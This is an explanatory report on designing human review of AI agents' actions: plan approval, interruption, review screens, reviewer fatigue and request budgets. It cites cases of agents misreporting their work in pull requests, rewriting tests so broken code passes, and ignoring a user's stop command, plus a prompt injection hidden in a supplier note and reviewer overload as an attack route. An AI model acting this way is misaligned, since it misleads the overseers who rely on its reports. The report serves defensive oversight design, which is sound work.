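When a decision does need a person, the reviewer can be asked to approve more than a single action, such as a plan. Approving each action separately is the most exact option, because the reviewer sees the command or the recipient, but it produces the most requests, and a single step reveals little about where the work is heading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes action-by-action oversight as already under strain and lists plan review among the alternatives.

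Reviewing a plan lets a person decide on many steps at once, before the agent has wasted work on a misunderstanding. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

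That is reasonable as long as the later check takes place. But in research that Felder and colleagues cite, other developers assumed the agent had followed the approved plan and reviewed the code less. A company could then require two checks and have people skip each one because they rely on the other. The assumption is also unsafe, since an analysis of 16,991 coding-agent runs found that agents often departed from their plans. Plan approval therefore needs software that compares each step with the plan and goes back to the reviewer when they differ.

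According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown and 3% of single permission requests. The gap shows that users can refuse, but not that they read plans more attentively, because a plan has many steps and one bad step is enough to reject it. If users objected to each step independently, and as rarely as they do to a single command, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

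Rejecting a plan may also only mean asking for a better version. Felder and colleagues' interviewees put more effort into planning when a task was large or unfamiliar, which leaves more to disagree with. In HULA, another coding system, engineers approved 82% of plans, so the 39% may depend heavily on the product and its users. A proper test of attention would plant flawed plans and commands and count how many of each people catch. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers did this only for commands.

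A reviewer can also approve a *mandate*, which gives the agent limited authority for a set time. For example, the agent may refund customers affected by Tuesday's outage up to £500 each, and £5,000 in total, until 6 p.m. Mandates save the most requests when many cases are alike, but the reviewer has to foresee the unusual ones. AWS advises making each standing approval revocable and tying it to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. It also advises excluding higher-risk actions or having someone regularly reconfirm the approval for them.

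Reviewers often find it easiest to approve a finished result, because they have something concrete to examine, but this works only if nothing irreversible happens before the review.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Some users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent.

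The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. The published averages don't show whether the people who approve automatically are the same ones who interrupt more. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

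The reasons people interrupt agents have little to do with danger. They most often did so to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped or missed.

People may not be able to interrupt an agent in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake, and the longest ran for more than 45 minutes, which few people will sit through. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. The software that runs the agent should therefore be able to cut off its access directly, so that a stop command works even if the model keeps going.

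Interruption works well for actions that someone can undo, such as editing code in a private copy, but not for a large payment or a deleted database, where the harm is done before anyone can react. A team can rely on interruption for the rows marked "allow" and "allow with undo" and keep its review gates for the few actions that need them.

### Where fixed rules fail

The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on where and when it runs. Anthropic's example is `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository. Pushing code to the team's private repository may be fine, but pushing the same code to a public one leaks it. A rule based only on the command's name has to allow both or block both, so it also needs to account for the destination and, in other cases, the amount or the current state of the data.

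In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so a single rating for "close tab" would be wrong for at least one of these browsers.

More detailed rules handle such cases better but take more work to maintain. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden. Having a model assign the categories saves work but adds errors. Yan simulated "never" rules using a model that categorized tools from their descriptions, and the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

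Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent has permission to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request satisfies every rule about single actions.

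Human reviewers don't reliably catch unsafe requests. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Software that tracked which files came from which sources did better and flagged 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without a record of those steps, it flagged only 16.

A simpler safeguard treats every outgoing action as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 29 attacks where they could identify the harmful action. The rule stopped all 29, while the rule based on reading and writing stopped 18. It added only nine stops across the 1,209 ordinary runs. All 11 extra catches came from treating web page requests as a possible way to leak data, so the result is weak evidence about other routes.

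Sorting decisions by consequence is harder when agents split the work. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent retrieving data, a second preparing a transaction and a third submitting it. Together they do something none could do alone, so the rules have to keep applying to the task as it passes between agents.

Finally, exceptions accumulate, as Claude Code users' broad allow-rules have. Each may have made sense when someone added it after repeated identical prompts. But people have little reason to remove it later, because an unnecessary exception causes no visible trouble until an agent misuses it. AWS advises against ever approving all future operations of one type, since this removes human oversight from all of them.

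An exception should have an expiry date and a named owner, who should see the actions it allowed before renewing it. A few gates should allow no exceptions. In *PegasusAI Studio*, submitting a workflow requires approval even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

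## What to show the reviewer

When a policy sends an action to a person, how well that person decides depends on what they can see, which is often just a command and an Approve button. Hossain and colleagues compared the ordinary approval prompt with three fuller versions. They split 80 unpaid volunteers evenly between the four prompts, and each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

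| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well, such as file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around what the action would do | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

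Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the facts better may also have reduced unsafe approvals, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

People took twice as long with the fullest version as with the barest, and they refused more harmless requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than most reviewers will see. If the same rates held where one request in 100 is unsafe, reviewers using the fullest version would miss about three fewer unsafe requests in every 1,000 requests reviewed, but they would refuse roughly 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. The fullest version is probably worth using for access to customer records, but not for small refunds. These figures are only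 a rough guide, because people who rarely see an unsafe request would behave differently.

### What a request should contain

A complete request shows the reviewer the exact action, the instruction it serves, what will change and for whom, whether anyone can undo it, which checks have run, what is still uncertain, and which choices are open to the reviewer.

The reviewer should see the action as the software will carry it out, with the real recipient, amount and file. If any of these change after approval, the software should ask again. Boonstra describes asking a coding agent, which had permission to act without approval, to create a button. The agent then clicked the button, which was connected to an old email agent with no safeguards, and fifty colleagues received false emails. A prompt to approve "click the new button" would have looked harmless, unlike one to approve "send 50 emails".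 The click alone doesn't show what will follow, so the review gate belongs at the point where the emails are sent.

The reviewer should see the user's exact instruction next to the action. The reviewer may not be the user, and even the user may have forgotten a restriction in the instruction.

A preview is the easiest way to show what will change, such as the text of the email, the old and new price, or the number of records. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all the students who used a general-purpose agent were dissatisfied when it sent an email without showing it to them first, though some had wanted no interruptions while it searched their files.

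*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests showing reversibility by colour, from green for easily undone to red for irreversible. If an action can be undone only until a certain time, showing that deadline is more useful, because a reviewer who sees that a payment can be cancelled until 6 p.m. knows how long they have to check it.

The reviewer should see what checks were planned and their results, including any checks that failed or never ran. Osmani advises teams to refuse to review code unless it comes with a statement of its purpose, the test output and proof that someone ran the code.

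An agent most easily leaves out its uncertainty. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

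Finally, reviewers need more choices than approving and refusing. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's autonomy study, when Claude Code stopped on its own initiative to ask something, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval in only 11%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also wanted to propose an alternative when the agent called them back for approval.

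A reviewer should be able to edit the action, ask a question, or pass the request to someone who knows more. An edited action needs to go through the automatic checks again, since reviewers can make typing errors. The request should also show the time limit and what will happen if nobody answers.

### One request, rewritten

Suppose the online shop's agent sends a reviewer this line, with an Approve button beneath it:

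`refund create --order 48213 --amount 400000 --to card_7f2`

A better request would contain the following.

| Part | What the reviewer sees | What they no longer look up |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund £4,000 to the Visa card ending 4471 for order 48213 | The unit of the amount (pence); which card |
| Instruction | Customer, 3 June: "One of the two sofas arrived torn. Please refund it." Shop rule: refund the price of damaged items | The customer's message; the rule |
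| Effect | The customer gets back the price of the whole order, two sofas at £2,000 each, at the shop's expense | The items and their prices |
| Undo | The shop can cancel until the 6 p.m. payment run | The deadline |
| Checks | The card matches the original payment; no earlier refund on this order; photo of one torn sofa, shown here | The original card; past refunds; proof of damage |
| Uncertain | No record that either sofa has come back | The return status |
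| Choices | Approve, change the amount, refuse, ask, or pass to the furniture team; the software refuses at 5 p.m. if nobody answers | What happens without an answer |

Showing the reviewer this information removes eleven lookups. At 15 seconds each, they would take nearly three minutes, and a busy reviewer would skip most of them. The original command gave no sign of a problem, but with the customer's message beside the amount, the reviewer can easily see that the customer wants a refund for one sofa and the agent is about to refund two. The reviewer changes the amount to £2,000, and the agent carries on without a second handoff.

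Nearly all of this can come straight from the order, payment and message systems. The agent's reasoning can go behind a link, because the reviewer doesn't need it to compare the message with the amount.

### Dividing a large piece of work

Some requests are too large for one person to judge, or cover matters that no single person understands. Software teams have a well-tested way to divide such requests among reviewers. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file lists parts of a project and the people or teams responsible for each. When someone proposes a change, GitHub asks the owners of every affected part to review it, and maintainers can require the owners' approval before the change is merged. If several people own the same part, approval from one of them is enough. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, because otherwise an agent could remove a reviewer by editing it.

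The same rule works outside code. If an agent prepares a sale for a shop, the pricing manager can review the discounts, the marketing team the customer email, and a lawyer the changed refund terms. Each reviewer should see their own part in full, a short statement of the overall goal, and anything in the other parts that theirs depends on, which for the lawyer includes what the email promises.

Some evidence from before coding agents suggests that smaller and cleaner changes are easier to review. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed changes to a small computer game. Half received two unrelated changes in one pull request, and half received them in separate pull requests. The group with separate pull requests reported fewer problems that weren't real, but did not find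 more of the actual defects or understand the purpose of the changes better.

A 2019 study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, which di Biase and colleagues cite, found that people reviewed small changes significantly better than long, complex ones. This is compatible with the result of di Biase and colleagues' experiment, because everyone in it still read both changes. Separating the changes made the material tidier but didn't give anyone less to read. The experiment also didn't test giving each part to a different person, which carries the main risk.

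A change can be unacceptable even when each part of it is acceptable on its own. Suppose an agent builds a new refund feature. The database team approves a field for each customer's refund limit, which is empty by default. The payments team approves code that treats an empty limit as no limit. Each choice is reasonable, but together they remove the refund limit for every customer by default. Neither team could have seen the problem by reviewing only its own part.

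One named person should therefore review the whole twice, preferably whoever will answer for the result, such as the manager who requested the feature. Before the work is split, they settle what each part may assume about the others, including what an empty limit means. After the owners have approved all the parts, and before anything takes effect, they examine the combined version in a test copy. They compare its total effect with the original instruction, check where the parts meet, and try the feature from start to finish, for example by requesting a refund for a customer with no limit set. They don't have to reread every part.

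If someone changes a part after the final approval, that approval should lapse. A chain of dependent pull requests held up Boonstra's team. Some parts got approval while related ones waited, which created more conflicts between the changes. When parts have to go live separately, a switch can keep the feature off until the final review.

Unsafe requests that depend on several earlier steps are still hard for reviewers to catch. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 7 of 30 such requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the better-arranged version. The numbers are small, but a one-sentence statement of the consequence may be too compressed for these cases. The researchers suggest showing how each step leads to the next.

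### When the agent describes its own work

A reviewer can't read everything an agent did, so they need a summary. The agent is the easiest source of one, but it is also the one asking for approval. It chooses what to mention, and if it wrongly believes that a step worked, the summary will repeat the error. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering food believed the agent's log when it listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

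Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with the actual changes in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They classed 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, as badly mismatched. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Two of the researchers also sorted 432 fully or partly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45%, was claiming a change the agent hadn't made, while 22% left out significant changes.

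The 1.7% figure is probably too low. It comes from a simple score that checks, for example, whether test files changed when the description mentions tests. In a sample the researchers labelled themselves, the score found only 55% of the bad mismatches, and it counted partly accurate descriptions as acceptable.

Maintainers accepted 28% of the pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code and 80% of the others, but this doesn't show that they noticed the false claims. Some of the mismatched pull requests had placeholder text or unfinished work, which few people would merge anyway.

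*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) concludes, more reassuringly, that agents' descriptions generally fit their code. It used language models to score how closely each description matched the change in meaning, and agents did about as well as people (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure). However, a description can be about the right subject and still mention a test that doesn't exist. Gong and colleagues tried a similar method with another model, and only 8% of the pull requests it flagged were bad mismatches. So most descriptions are probably about right, but a similarity score is not a good way to find those that aren't.

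### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation could help a reviewer find a mistake or just make the answer more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in August 2024 with 308 people, who answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI model. They varied whether the model was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it linked to sources. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

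| What the model gave | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

The explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. If the model were right nine times out of ten, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about nine points while making people worse at catching its mistakes. A team testing a review screen therefore has to count the mistakes reviewers miss separately from overall accuracy.

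Links to sources helped whether the model was right or wrong, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when it was wrong. Explanations that contradicted themselves did help, as people given wrong advice then got 30% of answers right, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. Such contradictions are probably rarer now, because models have improved a lot since 2024. The percentages are low because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, and reviewers who know their subject should do better.

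In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. But the study tested each format on only two wrong answers, and the tasks differed between formats, so the tasks may explain some of the gap.

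The researchers then built the checklist into a new screen, with links from each requirement to the supporting steps, and tried it on 12 other people. Those who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 using the original log. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new screen and 73% with the log. But people who missed an error were more confident in their answer with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The checklist may have contributed, because it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. All of these differences are uncertain with only 12 people.

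These results seem to conflict with Hossain and colleagues' finding that more information led to fewer unsafe approvals, most likely because the two studies gave people different kinds of information. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers received recorded facts and the user's own restriction, which they could check the action against, while Kim and colleagues' participants received an argument for the answer. A review request should prioritize facts that could show that the agent is wrong.

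More detail can make automatic reviewers raise more false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models checked a set of work, half of it correct and half flawed. When they also saw a detailed account of how the work was done, their misses fell from 1.4% to zero, but false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Including the account was worthwhile only if a miss did about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described is an easy change, and it cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. The results are also a reason to consider hiding the agent's account from an automatic reviewer.

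### Making the evidence hard to miss

Any evidence that could decide the case, such as the photo of the torn sofa, should already be on the reviewer's screen, because most people won't click a link to see it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened one on only 26% of the occasions when they could. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though more careful people may also be more likely to click. Links to the original evidence are still the easiest safeguard against a misleading summary, and they are fine for anything that wouldn't decide the case.

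A separate model can write the summary. Boonstra's team at Google attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, describing what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. The second model isn't the one requesting approval, but it will repeat the agent's errors if it reads only the agent's account, so it should work from the changed files and the recorded actions. Osmani warns that models tend to share blind spots, especially those from the same family, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems.

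Ordinary software should supply whatever it can compute, such as totals, recipients, changed files and test results. Hossain and colleagues' file-tracking software uses the agent's recorded commands and never the agent's own description. It still missed seven of 120 violations and returned "unknown" for six. When part of the record was missing, the share of multi-step violations it caught fell from 86% to 64%. The screen has to show where information is missing, because reviewers may trust a false statement from a monitoring tool more than one from the agent. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when the tool is wrong.

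A review request should list changed or deleted tests before the number of tests that passed. Osmani describes agents that break a feature and then rewrite the test to expect the broken behaviour, so every test passes.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned work with them, occasionally watched them, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched closely, perhaps because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Most of what they described was review afterwards, where they used four shortcuts:

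- They took the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

The interviews show that these habits exist among experienced users, but not how common they are or how many errors get through. Some developers were much stricter, and one read and approved every line. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can check. A team can design review requests for these shortcuts by highlighting where the agent departed from its plan, listing edited tests first, putting the riskiest change at the top for people who skim, and making it easy to pass unfamiliar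 work to someone else.

The developers also struggled to review code they hadn't written. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other things too. A request that follows a correction should therefore mark what has changed since the reviewer last looked.

For unfamiliar code, Osmani proposes a decision log in which the agent states what it was trying to do and which options it rejected. The log should save reviewers a lot of guessing, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest it could also make a bad change more convincing.

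Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such habits will get worse, and summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an overseer has to follow the agent's plan, actions and likely consequences while doing their own work. Current interfaces show the agent's processing instead of what the person needs to judge it, so people skim and approve. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill to recognise mistakes. If developers then train models to win approval, the models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed requests, which people will examine even less.

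The early steps of the argument are better supported than the later ones. This is a position paper with no experiment. The interviews support the claim about skimming, but the two papers are not independent because Passi co-wrote both. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other uses of automation and AI, including an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

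Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts once a person authorises it. Another is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that reading explanations takes the attention that people are losing, and that no interface can fix a productivity target that rewards quick approval. Hossain and colleagues' results are a reason for more optimism about tools, since better information more than halved unsafe approvals. But their sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with months of use.

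Several of the proposed remedies apply directly to the review request. The software can offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation, group related actions for the reviewer to judge together, and ask the reviewer what assumption an approval rests on. It can also compare the agent's summary with the raw log. For serious decisions, a suggested remedy is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence them.

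All of these except the automatic comparison take reviewers' time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. The last remedy should therefore be kept for a few expensive cases. In the sofa example, the reviewer would read the customer's message and the order, enter the refund they thought was due, and only then see the agent's figure of £4,000.

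## How many requests a reviewer can judge well

Reviewers who have stopped reading requests carefully will answer even well-designed ones poorly. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically took 33 seconds to answer the fullest version of a request. At that pace, a reviewer could answer about 109 requests an hour, but the number they can judge well may be much lower. No study gives a limit that would suit every team, but the research explains much of what makes accuracy fall, and a team can use that to look for its own limit.

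### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a controlled experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action.

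| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89.0%. The classifier alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6. The number both caught and the number both missed follow from the published totals, and the results suggest that these testers would have been a weak backup. If they had checked only the commands the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

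Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably accounts for some of the drop, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, those who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start. The low starting rate is also a bigger problem than the drop. Fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so a break could at best return a tired tester to that rate.

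The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do harm. Developers protecting their own codebase might be more careful. Anthropic also sells the alternative to manual review.

The most serious gap is that the comparison covers only dangerous prompts, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The experiment can't show whether the testers or the classifier decide better overall, because it didn't measure how many harmless commands each would have stopped.

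People do much better when harmful requests are common and reviewers are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and across 40,000 games the average player missed a third of them. Some players caught every threat by blocking nearly everything. Of the 35% who caught them all, only about three in five blocked no more than a fifth of the safe commands. In Yan's simulated day, the people who blocked 60% of the overreaching actions still let through 94% of the necessary ones.

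These studies used different commands, people and instructions, so the gap between 14% and 60% or more doesn't measure the effect of rarity. Older research comes closer to isolating that effect.

### Why people miss harm when it is rare

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work.

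The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second one was a study. But they had more reason to be careful in the first, where they believed the patients were real, so motivation is unlikely to explain the gap.

When harm is rare, people could become worse at recognising it or want more evidence before they object. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large change in how much evidence people want, but no reliable change in their ability to recognise what they were looking for. Professional screeners and radiologists were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

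This shift is tempting because it can greatly reduce the total number of errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a reviewer misses 16% of those and refuses 16% of the harmless ones. That comes to about 2 misses and 157 false alarms. If the same reviewer demands more evidence before refusing, then under the standard model of such decisions, they could miss half the harmful requests but refuse only 2.3% of the harmless ones. That comes to 5 misses and about 23 false alarms, which reduces the total from about 159 errors to 28.

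Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a request is better unless a miss does about 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss may not do that much harm when the request is for a small refund, but it certainly does when the request is to delete a production database. A reviewer whose manager counts only speed and complaints will drift toward requiring stronger evidence in both cases.

Feedback can make this worse. The shift was larger in studies that told people after every decision whether they were right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. A screen that shows "no problem" after each approval could have the same effect.

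*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Each of the 60 participants searched 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when only 10% of the searches contained a T, and mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

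This doesn't fully fit the pooled results, because a wandering mind should make people worse at recognising a target, not just slower to object. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably works in both ways. Breaks and varied work should help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but they would do less for one who is paying attention and expects every request to be harmless.

Searching a picture is also different from judging a shell command. Medical software is a closer comparison, because it interrupts doctors with warnings they must read and then act on or dismiss. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional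 reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

Whether clinicians heeded warnings depended on how many arrived together and how many contained nothing new. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and new reminders didn't lose their effect over the following months, so the clinicians weren't simply worn out by their workload or by seeing the same kind of warning for a long time. The study compares clinicians with each other, so it can't prove that removing some reminders would make people heed the rest.

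When most warnings are false, people can start dismissing them automatically. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this habit and cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of 48 studies found that alerts had mainly negative effects. Some nurses switched alarms off, much as developers bypass permission prompts.

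*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who over-trust an automated system stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they no longer notice when the system is wrong. The loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about would make those errors even harder to spot.

Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97% in August. Users may have trusted Claude more, the commands may have become safer, or users may have read less before approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A team therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a reason to stop asking for approval.

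### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each request makes the reviewer a little worse at judging the next, asking about everything may let more harm through than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model, drawing on earlier work on learning to defer that allows for fatigue. A router gives each action a risk score, sends everything above a threshold to a person and allows the rest. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action is

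r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests they have reviewed and C is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each one. They catch 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through without review, but it also tires the reviewer sooner. Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents and looked for the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got past both the router and the reviewer.

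| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers, so the result shows only what follows if people tire in this way. The set is also small, with 125 actions that Turan chose as hard cases and labelled alone. Of these, 83 count as dangerous, so the set is very different from a queue in which nearly everything is harmless. The labels are debatable too. When three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes rated the same actions, one called 87 of them safe and another only 45.

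The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, escalating every action to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would let about 52% of the dangerous ones through by this formula. The published figure is 57%, which suggests that more of them came late, when the simulated reviewer was tired.

The safest escalation rate in the model, 64% of actions, is also well above the reviewer's capacity, since it sends 80 requests to someone who is reliable for only 25. The rate is this high because the router is bad at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, and an exhausted reviewer who catches 20% of the dangerous ones is still safer than no review. With a better router, the safest rate would be lower.

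Anthropic's figures support a rough version of the same argument without the assumed curve. Suppose people catch 17% of dangerous commands in a short queue and 5% in a long one. If a router shortens the queue, people catch more dangerous commands overall as long as it still sends them at least 30% of those commands (0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 0.29). This holds only if queue length caused the entire drop from 17% to 5%. The long queue also offered little protection, since people missed 95% of the dangerous commands in it.

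An attacker can cause the overload on purpose, by burying one malicious action among dozens of harmless requests.

### Setting a request budget

A *request budget* is the largest number of requests one reviewer may receive in a session or a day. Suppose the online shop's agents send one reviewer 200 requests a day, including two harmful ones. The team might start with a budget of 40 requests a session and two sessions a day, with different work in between. Forty is a guess that stays below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst.

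The team then has to test the guess. It can log each request's position in the session, plant a few known harmful requests, and see where the catch rate starts to fall. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a simpler warning sign: reviewers spend less time per request while their approval rate stays the same. They also point out that such tracking is workplace surveillance and stops working once it becomes a target, since reviewers who know that managers look at reading time can leave requests open without reading them.

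Borrowing a limit on requests per reviewer from another field is risky. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who got fewer than 10. But the nurses rated their own vigilance, and an alert about a drug may take more or less effort than a request to pay a refund.

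With a budget of 80 a day, the shop has 120 requests too many. Hiring a second reviewer would leave each person with 100, still over budget, and one request in 100 would still be harmful. Removing 120 harmless requests would bring the first reviewer within budget, shorten the queue and raise the share of harmful requests to one in 40. A team should therefore lower the escalation rate before it adds staff, and hire when the requests that need a person exceed the budget.

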